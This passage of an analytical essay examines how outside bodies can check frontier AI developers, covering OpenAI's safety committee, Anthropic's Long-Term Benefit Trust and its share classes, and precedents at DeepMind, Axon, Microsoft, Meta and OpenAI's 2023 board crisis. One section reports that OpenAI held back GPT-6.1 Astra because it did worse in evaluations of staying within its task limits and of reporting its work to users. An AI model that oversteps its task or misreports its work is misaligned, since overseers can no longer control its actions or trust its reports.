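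California's attorney general also enforces SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken that law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars. That would still be small compared with the revenue from a successful model.

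Since May 2026 OpenAI has used a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. It mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. OpenAI presents material updates to the committee "for oversight", while the company's legal department runs the process. The document does not require the committee's consent before an update takes effect.

### Caputo and the groups below the board

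Even a committee that could not be dismissed would need someone to tell it what a model can do. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argued that everyone who provided this information at OpenAI depended on the chief executive. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, which he was writing about, a technical team studied the models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board, and nothing in the framework protected them from dismissal. If the technical team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore had to rely on groups the chief executive controlled to learn whether it should overrule him.

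Caputo took his remedies from independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and its money does not come from Congress. OpenAI's later published rules adopt none of his three proposals for the advisory group:

| Caputo's proposal | OpenAI's published rules since then |
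|---|---|
| Protect members from removal | No protection. Members serve one-year terms, which the chief executive can renew |
| Have the board ratify appointments | The chief executive or his delegate appoints. The 2025 version does not mention consulting the board |
| Set aside funds that don't depend on the company's growth | No separate fund. The chief executive or his delegate provides the resources |

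OpenAI has instead strengthened the safety committee, one level up. The chair's exclusion from the company's board, the right to see that board's papers and the California memorandum all came after Caputo wrote. These changes make it easier for the committee to overrule the chief executive, but they don't help it find out when it should. Employees might be able to inform the committee, since the framework lets them ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. A member with Christiano's technical background may also be able to judge raw results without a summary, if he gets to see them.

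Caputo accepted that his proposals would create friction and take resources from other work. They might also make engineers more careful about what they told a protected advisory group, a drawback he did not discuss. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people tell less to someone who can overrule them. The group could still only advise, but engineers might respond to it in the same way if the board usually followed its advice. Caputo thought outside regulation would be necessary even if a company adopted everything he proposed.

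### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, due out the next month, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. It fell short both in staying within the limits of its task and in reporting its work to users.

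Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays CNBC's report, attributes the decision to OpenAI. In November OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Neither the article nor OpenAI's statement identifies who decided. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but the written procedure is not evidence of what happened. The safety committee may have demanded the halt, told management that it would object, or heard about the decision afterwards. Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month, but the timing doesn't show whether he or the committee influenced the decision.

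The episode is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, at least when the company is under heavy scrutiny. It provides little evidence about the committee's power, because management had already chosen to stop and left the committee no decision to overrule. The two delays that Kolter described would be better evidence if management had wanted to release those models at the time. Under the memorandum, the company must publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose in the first one when and how the committee has used its powers.

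## What Anthropic's documents give its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who help choose the company's board. Management cannot simply dismiss the trustees, but the trustees have no stated power over any model. By contrast, OpenAI's safety committee has a written power to halt releases but little protection from the directors who appoint it.

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and went public on 19 November 2026. In the prospectus it published for investors beforehand, Anthropic keeps the trust and adds a second centre of power, a company through which its seven co-founders vote together.

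### Who votes on what

In most companies, a shareholder with more shares has more votes. Anthropic has five classes of share with very different rights, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General shareholder matters, one vote per share |
| F | The co-founders, through Founder LLC | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the total vote |
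| T | The trust | Electing and removing "Class T" directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

Class F is a single share. Its 50.1 per cent of the vote does not shrink when Anthropic issues more Class A shares, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four of the seven founders can therefore settle any general shareholder vote, even if everyone else disagrees. Only founders who remain have a vote, so if two left, three of the other five would be enough.

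Class T is also a single share, which the trust cannot sell and which gives it no part of the profits. The founders' 50.1 per cent does not count when the trust elects its directors. This is the strongest part of the trust's position, because in an ordinary company someone with a majority of the votes could replace the whole board.

### Three directors and a shared seat

The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors outright, according to an Associated Press account published in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. This account is more exact than the common one, which says that the trust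 appoints and removes four directors.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares are listed, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating committee, which lets her help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

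Neither the trust nor the founders, acting alone, can dismiss the seventh director. On the removal test, this director is therefore more secure than the three whom the trust can replace at any time. But both sides must accept the candidate, which favours someone the founders expect to find reasonable.

A board normally decides who sits on its committees, so unless the charter fixes the nominating committee's membership, four directors could try to change it. To do this, the trust would need the vote of the seventh director or of a director the founders elected.

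### Electing directors and approving decisions

Trustees vote for directors before anyone can foresee most of the decisions those directors will make, and the trust cannot tell the directors how to vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

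The trust also has only indirect power over the people who run the company. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had its full powers. NDTV Profit reads the prospectus the same way. Only the board can dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, so trustees who wanted to remove him would need a board that agreed.

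Anthropic does not need to ask the trustees before it starts a training run. The run goes ahead unless the trustees learn about it, object and persuade enough directors to stop it.

Dismissing a director is also a clumsy way to change a decision about one model. Suppose the trustees think a director has judged nine important questions well but is wrong about a tenth, whether to release a model. If they remove the director, they lose that person's good judgment on everything else, and they may struggle to recruit a successor who expects the same treatment. They may sensibly keep the director and accept the release, even if they think it is a mistake.

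Electing directors has one advantage over an approval right that covers only listed decisions. The board has authority over the whole business, so a cautious director can also question how the company uses a model internally. This matters at Anthropic because, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, its business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and most of that work will happen inside the company. However, a director who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the plan that Anthropic has told investors it needs to keep up with its rivals.

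### From an objection to a halt

Suppose that Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks and the trustees think it is too dangerous. They could try to stop it as follows, though the times are only rough estimates:

1. **Read the evidence (several days).** Under the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company went ahead with a release. They might need outside experts to help them judge the reports.
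2. **Ask management to wait (a day or two).** Many disputes would probably end here, since management has good reasons not to fight the people who choose much of its board.
3. **Ask the directors to order a delay (several days).** If all seven directors vote, four have to support it.
4. **Replace directors who refuse (a day, or several months).** Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, the only holder of a class of shares can usually vote in writing without calling a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. Finding qualified people who are willing to join in the middle of a dispute takes far longer. When the trust first gained the right to fill a board seat, in autumn 2023, it did not fill it until the following May.
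5. **Find a fourth vote (unknown).** The trust can replace only three directors alone, so it has to persuade the seventh director or one whom the founders elected.
6. **Enforce the order (a day, or several weeks).** If the chief executive ignored the board, the directors would have to dismiss him and find someone who would comply.

If the trustees had three replacements ready and the seventh director agreed with them, they might finish within the two weeks. If they still had to find candidates, the model would probably be on sale for months before the new directors met. The directors could still withdraw it, because Anthropic runs its main models on servers it controls or rents and does not publish their weights, but they could not undo any harm it had already done.

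The fifth step is the hardest. If the three new directors vote to halt the release and the founders' three vote against, the seventh director decides. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is 3–3, the motion fails and the company releases the model. But if a company rule required the board's approval before every release, the same 3–3 split would block the release.

The trustees do not need management to call a vote, but they depend on management to tell them about matters they might vote on. The reports in the first step cover finished models, and the trustees may learn of a training run only after it has begun.

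Going public has changed the fourth step. A listed American company generally has to announce a director's removal within four business days, so investors, customers and employees would soon hear about the dispute. Gadinis thinks the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as Anthropic's other safeguards. The threat of publicity might persuade management to delay a model, but it could equally discourage the trustees from acting, because people would blame them if the share price fell.

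### How independent are the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the founders took part. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Reuters and Associated Press accounts of the prospectus mention no change to the length of the terms. Critics treat the short terms as a weakness. The weakness is less serious because the other trustees, rather than management, decide on renewals. The danger is that three trustees who get on well with management could replace two who don't within a year, without the company doing anything.

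The trust's membership has changed a lot. Early trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who has since left the trust. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it published a farewell in which Robinson praised the company's commitment to safety. Nothing in it suggests that anyone forced him out, but it is weak evidence either way, because a trustee who left after a quarrel might well write the same thing.

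Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. If he is right, the trustees may be good at spotting conflicts of interest but have to rely on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

The trustees have less of a financial conflict of interest than most people connected with the company. The prospectus describes them as largely shielded from Anthropic's financial results, and the trust's share would be worth no more to them if the company doubled in value. This protects them from a financial temptation that OpenAI's Foundation has. But it does not settle who pays for the trustees' time, staff and lawyers, all of which they would need in a dispute lasting months.

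Access to information is harder to secure. The first version of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, but the board could reject the trust's advice. A later version gave the trust a more useful right, to see reports on new models, but the company has rewritten the policy more than once. The trustees' access would be better protected if the charter gave them a right to these reports that management could not take away.

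The trustees also have to consider who can sue them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The trust is meant to benefit humanity, and Locke would have wanted its beneficiaries to be able to sue, but under this design only the company and its investors can. A trustee who blocked a profitable release would probably have more to fear from the company and its investors than one who never objected.

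### How independent are the directors?

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a central aim. The directors the trust elects owe duties to the whole company, but they also know that the trust put them on the board. If the research on co-opted boards is a guide, they should be more willing to challenge management than directors management chose.

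The directors are less insulated from financial pressure than the trustees. Listed companies usually pay directors partly in shares, and if Anthropic does the same, a director who votes to hold back a valuable model could lose money. Directors also have to deal with shareholders who want a return. The prospectus warns investors that the board may put the company's public benefit purpose before profit, which makes a decision to hold back a model easier to defend but does not require one.

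Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, as OpenAI's does, but Reuters described no power for Anthropic's committee to stop a release. If it can only advise, stopping a release would still require a majority of the board. Reuters named two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how binding outside approval works because drug companies cannot sell their products without a regulator's consent.

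Independent directors make up a majority of Anthropic's board and fill its audit and pay committees. The evidence on co-opted directors suggests that the label "independent" is a weak guide to whether a director would refuse a release. It matters more here that the founders cannot elect or dismiss three of the seven directors.

### Who can change the trust?

Critics also complain that Anthropic never published the agreement governing the trust and that shareholders could overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

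The first complaint is weaker now because the company's charter became available in 2024 and the prospectus sets out what the Class T share can do. But the charter mostly governs the company. Readers still need the trust agreement, which governs the trustees, to learn on what grounds a trustee can lose a seat or how many trustees must agree to remove a director.

The second complaint was accurate for the private company. The trust's designers said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share would rise as the company's technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the arrangement. They called the trust a modest experiment, and an experiment needs a way to correct mistakes. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported criticism that a supermajority of investors could still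 end the arrangement, though the same critics thought Anthropic had a better governance model than OpenAI.

The prospectus appears to have changed whose votes matter most. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, and their number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This makes it harder for outside investors to remove the trust to raise profits, but it leaves the decision with people who work at Anthropic, the company the trust is supposed to be able to restrain.

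The need to win over both the founders and the employees adds little protection if the two groups nearly always agree. Some employees joined because they worry about AI, and might defend a trust that had stopped a dangerous model. Those who have pledged a lot of their shares to charity would gain much less from a higher share price, though their chosen charities would still benefit. But employees hear the founders' side of any dispute first, and often trust them.

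Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very difficult to change because several parties must agree. Both accounts can be true, because a demanding procedure may still be quick when the people who must agree are colleagues.

It is also unclear how long the trust's share will last. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of the earlier charter by the website AI Lab Watch, concluded that Class T would exist forever unless the trust itself chose otherwise. The prospectus considers the possibility that Class T will end, and also that a holder will not share Anthropic's mission. According to Reuters, the company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". In either case the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but there might be no independent body able to remove them for neglecting that duty.

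### Who decides on a release?

Kevin Frazier, the law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The press accounts of the filing at least partly support him. They describe who elects directors and who votes on shareholder matters, but none mentions a person or body that must approve a release.

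Delaware law gives a company's board authority over the business unless the charter says otherwise, and the board delegates most decisions to managers. Anthropic's board could therefore forbid a release or require its approval for each one. The second version of the Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who were to share it with the board and the trust before going ahead.

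In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board has formal authority over releases, but management usually has real authority. Frazier's finding matters because, without an explicit rule, a release decision may never reach the directors. Management decides which releases are important enough to bring to them, and a model can be on the market before they ask about it. Anthropic could fix this with a short rule requiring a majority of the board to approve every frontier model release and large training run in advance. The trust would still have no veto of its own, but its directors would be able to vote before a release or training run went ahead.

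### The trust against the founders

One argument that the trust is powerful is its independence from the founders and investors. The founders control every general shareholder vote but cannot remove three of the directors, and neither could public investors, even if they bought every Class A share. The trustees choose their own successors and gain nothing from a higher share price. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns investors that the trust's interests may differ from theirs and that its structure could make it harder to remove directors through a shareholder vote.

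Sceptics can reply that three of seven directors cannot block a decision on their own. The founders elect three others and probably control the committee that can block a fourth. They also run the company, so they decide what the trustees hear and when. If a dispute became bad enough, they could ask employees to help overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for as long as Class F lasts.

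Anthropic has also told different audiences different things about how disruptive its governance might be. It tells the public that the trust can hold the company to its mission. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, worried investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. The two assurances are compatible if the trust works slowly, through elections, but then it could not stop a release on short notice.

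The sceptics have the better case about any single release, particularly if the founders are united, but the trust's defenders are more convincing about the company's general direction. Over several years, three directors who take safety seriously can ask awkward questions, demand evidence and win over a colleague. Anthropic's founders, who all came from OpenAI and have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, may also want the same things as the trustees. As long as the two sides agree, outsiders cannot tell which would win a dispute.

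### When the founders have gone

The balance of power will shift when most of the founders have left and the Class F share expires. Class E will expire with it, so employees will also lose their special votes. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But he thinks the founders' control will last well beyond the time when Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world, so the company may already have made its most dangerous decisions before the trust takes over.

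At that point the board will also become staggered, with three groups of similar size each serving three-year terms. This protects a company against a hostile buyer, who has to win at least two annual elections to gain a majority, but it could also slow down the trust. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Staggering will make little difference to the trust if it keeps its power to remove directors at will. Otherwise, the trustees will not be able to dismiss a director over a disagreement about a release, and if their directors are spread across all three groups, replacing them all will take between two and three years.

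## What happened when outside bodies refused or objected

No dispute between Anthropic and its trust over a model has become public. At other technology companies, a few panels and boards have objected to something the company was doing, and some of those disputes became public. Most of these bodies could only advise, so their history is weak evidence about binding approval rights, but it is better evidence about how companies treat a body they created once it becomes inconvenient.

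### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health division in February 2016. The division's main product, Streams, was a phone app that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing kidney damage. DeepMind also announced a panel of nine outsiders to review the division's work.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel could not block a product, but it had unusual freedom to investigate and publish. Its first annual report (2017) described almost unfettered access. Members signed no confidentiality agreement, could speak to the press whenever they wished, and hired their own experts without DeepMind's approval. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year and agreed to pay more when it spent £59,315.

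The positions of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's own members were less secure. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose them personally, though none had worked with him before. They served one-year terms without pay. They soon asked for a fee and for staggered three-year terms, with no more than a third of members leaving in any year. According to the panel's second annual report (2018), they agreed with DeepMind that members would receive £6,157 a year and serve one year at first, with up to three years suggested. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision.

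DeepMind took much of the panel's advice on specific problems. It fixed, or planned to fix, minor security weaknesses found by the panel's testers. When the panel asked it to publish future contracts with public hospitals, DeepMind put the next ones on its website. Dominic King, who led the Streams team, wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

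DeepMind Health had promised to do more than the law required, for example by never connecting patient data to Google accounts or services. In the 2018 report, the reviewers also asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, could order the division to break such promises, and whether a new chief executive could drop them. They urged DeepMind to entrench the division's separation from Alphabet.

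Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. It said that hospitals would keep control of patient data but did not mention the panel. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. A DeepMind spokesperson quoted by MacSurfer said the panel had been a structure for a British entity and was unlikely to be right for a global effort.

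That explanation is plausible, and there is no public evidence that Google closed the panel to punish it. But the move showed that the owner could end a commitment to outside review by reorganising the company, which answered the reviewers' question. Long terms for the reviewers would not have prevented this. The reviewers would have needed a right that also bound Alphabet, or one that stayed with the product wherever it moved.

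According to 2019 press reports relayed by ArnoldIT's *Google* (2019), members had also questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. Either the access they praised in 2017 had narrowed, or they had found it was not enough.

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. Google chose the members and could dissolve the council at any time. It did so about a week later, before the council had met. According to Techzine's *Google also disbanded AI watchdog focused on health care*, critics had objected to some members' past statements and positions. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigrants.

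Google's council ended before it had a chance to object to anything, so we can't tell from this case how Google would have treated a refusal. The case shows that a company's staff can get an outside body shut down without having any formal say over it. Google alone had picked the members, so nobody else had much reason to defend them.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018. The company appointed the members and did not have to follow their advice. At first it did, agreeing in 2019 not to put facial recognition on body cameras after the board advised against it.

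In spring 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings, a much wider use than the one the board had rejected. Board members objected publicly, and Smith paused the project within days. Nine of the twelve members resigned anyway. They said in a joint statement that they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

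The vote did not stop Smith's announcement, but the public outcry that followed made him pause. Members can resign in protest only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer critics. Axon followed the board's earlier advice against facial recognition for about six years, but in December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with the technology. Most of the members who had given that advice had left long before.

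### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

The Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor, came closer to being an approver of frontier models. Microsoft described it in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff documented in detail how they had tested the model and reduced its risks, and the board reviewed these records. The companies set up the process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4.

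Each company had some independence from the other, but both would profit from a release, so neither was a disinterested outsider. They had also created the board together and could presumably have agreed to end it.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval, as Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in 2026. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their account, in which OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead. In 2024 Microsoft at first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests used no OpenAI models. It then acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

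OpenAI's directors were slow to hear about it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell them, although he was present. There is no public sign that Microsoft faced any penalty. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot built on GPT-4 in February 2023 despite OpenAI's warnings about the risks.

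A second account comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit. She said Altman had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by a safety board, apparently this one. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). A jury later rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish whether her account is right.

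The safety board is not known to have refused anything in either episode. The danger was that people with access to a model would decide that the rule did not apply to them, or would not ask for approval. Engineers running a small test on real users may not think of it as a "first release". The rule's drafter can address this by defining release to include any use by outsiders, however few. But the approver also needs a way to find out about a planned release, such as a technical lock that keeps a model from reaching outside users until the approver consents.

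### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board controlled the whole company, including its commercial arm. Its six members were Altman, his deputy Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people who did not work at OpenAI: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

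That autumn, Sutskever sent the three outsiders secret memos based on some 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents. The memos alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and had deceived them about safety procedures, according to Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*. Events then moved quickly:

- **17 November.** Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman, explaining only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company. Murati became interim chief executive.
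- **18–19 November.** Altman gathered advisers and lawyers at his house in San Francisco, in what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile". Investors pressed for his return. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, in Murati's place.
- **20 November.** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
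- **21 November.** The directors agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed on.

The departing directors won an outside investigation of Altman's conduct, and neither he nor Brockman immediately got his board seat back. The directors also wanted a new board that could oversee the investigation independently, but Farrow and Marantz report that the two new members, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, were chosen after close conversations with Altman. He had texted Nadella a proposal in which Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would form the board and "bret handles the investigation".

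### Why the directors acted

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not a full report. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

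The new directors oversaw the inquiry, so their links with Altman are a reason for caution about this finding. But Shear had already said publicly that the old board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and he had no obvious reason to help Altman's side, since that board had appointed him.

Altman's adviser Chris Lehane instead called the dismissal a coup by "effective altruists", members of a movement that tries to do the most good and often worries about AI. Altman attributed the criticism to his habit of avoiding conflict. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

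These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors were not trying to stop a particular model, so WilmerHale's finding can be accurate. But the board relied on its chief executive to tell it whether safety reviews had taken place. If the directors thought he had misled them about those reviews, they had reason to doubt that they could oversee safety at all.

### Power over the company and power over a model

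Nobody outside OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat, and employees had no vote. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left because they were about to control a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's job offers made the employees' threat to leave credible, since Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. In practice, the staff and Microsoft together decided who ran OpenAI, although the board had the formal authority.

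For-cause protection, long terms and fixed salaries would not have saved the directors, because these rules protect an approver from dismissal and the pressure on the directors came from people who could leave.

The board members also hurt themselves by giving the staff only one vague sentence of explanation while Altman's advisers made a public case for his return. Employees who might have sided with the board had little evidence to support doing so. An approver that expects to refuse something valuable therefore needs the freedom to publish its reasons quickly, and lawyers and press staff who do not work for the developer.

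The directors dismissed Altman rather than refusing consent to a model, so these events did not test an approval right. Dismissing a popular chief executive is a much greater shock to a company than delaying a product. Employees who would resign over Altman might accept a three-month delay without complaint, and some would welcome it. Kolter's testimony that nobody pushed back when OpenAI's present safety committee asked for delays is consistent with this.

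Still, staff could revolt against an approver, as they did against OpenAI's board, if a refusal threatened their chance to sell shares. When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

OpenAI responded by giving its new board a narrower power. A month after Altman's return, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which let the board reverse executives' safety decisions, as The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported. This power is easier to use than dismissal because the board can reverse a decision without removing the person who made it, but the board has to learn of the decision in time.

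### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what Facebook, Instagram and Threads allow people to post, has lasted much longer than the panels at DeepMind, Google and Axon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in 2018 that he would set up an independent body to hear appeals. The company, then called Facebook, was facing anger over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users, and over its part in spreading hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar.

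Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back money it has already given if it dislikes a ruling. But it remains the only contributor, as a founding member of the board notes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, so the board could gradually run out of money if Meta declined to give more.

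Meta chose many of the first members of its Oversight Board, which now recruits its own. Under the board's charter, members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees, whom Meta appointed, can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for the content of a decision. Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board, so Meta can block any change that would give the board more power.

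The board's design meets the tests of independence much better than any of the advisory panels' designs did. Its main weakness is limited access to information. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and board member, said on the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that members have only a "keyhole" into Meta's operations, but that this is far more than any other outsider has.

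### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

The board's rulings bind Meta only on whether a particular post stays up. Yoshino compares the board's work to that of a constitutional court. Members first ask whether Meta applied its own rules correctly, and then whether those rules respect international human rights law. If the rules are at fault, the board can recommend changes. Meta must respond publicly but does not have to agree.

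*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board had made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by 2026, and that Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations. The 75 per cent figure is the board's own count and includes advice that Meta took only in part. Members may also avoid recommending things they expect Meta to reject, which would raise the rate without giving them more influence.

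The hardest test of a binding ruling came in 2023, when the board ordered Meta to remove a video that it had left up. In the video, Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Yoshino recalls that board members waited anxiously for Meta's response, because Hun Sen could have shut down the country's internet or expelled Facebook. Meta took the video down, as it had promised in advance to do when the board ordered a removal. It declined to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, which the board had recommended but Meta had not promised to do.

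Most rulings burden Meta far less. Yoshino says many overturn obvious mistakes that Meta would have corrected if its staff had reviewed them properly. He now thinks the board's recommendations have had more effect than its rulings. For example, Meta began to label manipulated media after the board criticised its rules in a case about an altered video of President Biden. Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation from inside the company, says senior staff who once tried to stop the project came to value the board.

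In January 2025 Meta made much larger changes without the board. It announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and relax its rules on hateful conduct. The board could overrule Meta on individual posts, but it had no vote on general policies like these and could not restore the old ones. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and recommended that the company assess their effects on human rights.

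The founding member who wrote for Just Security has publicly condemned Meta's retreat from moderation. This is decent evidence that members feel free to criticise the company that funds them, but it does not show that their criticism can change a decision the company's chief executive cares about.

Meta's good record of obeying its Oversight Board on individual posts is weak evidence that a frontier AI developer would obey a body that refused a release. One release can be worth billions of dollars, so the stakes are more like those of Meta's general policies, on which the company kept the last word. The share of decisions reviewed would also differ. The board reviews a tiny fraction of the disputes on Meta's platforms, whereas a developer makes so few major releases that an approver could review them all.

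The board also usually acts after a post has been published, so a post that it orders Meta to remove may already have reached millions of people. A body with approval rights over AI models would have to decide before they are trained or released.

### What the members recommend for AI companies

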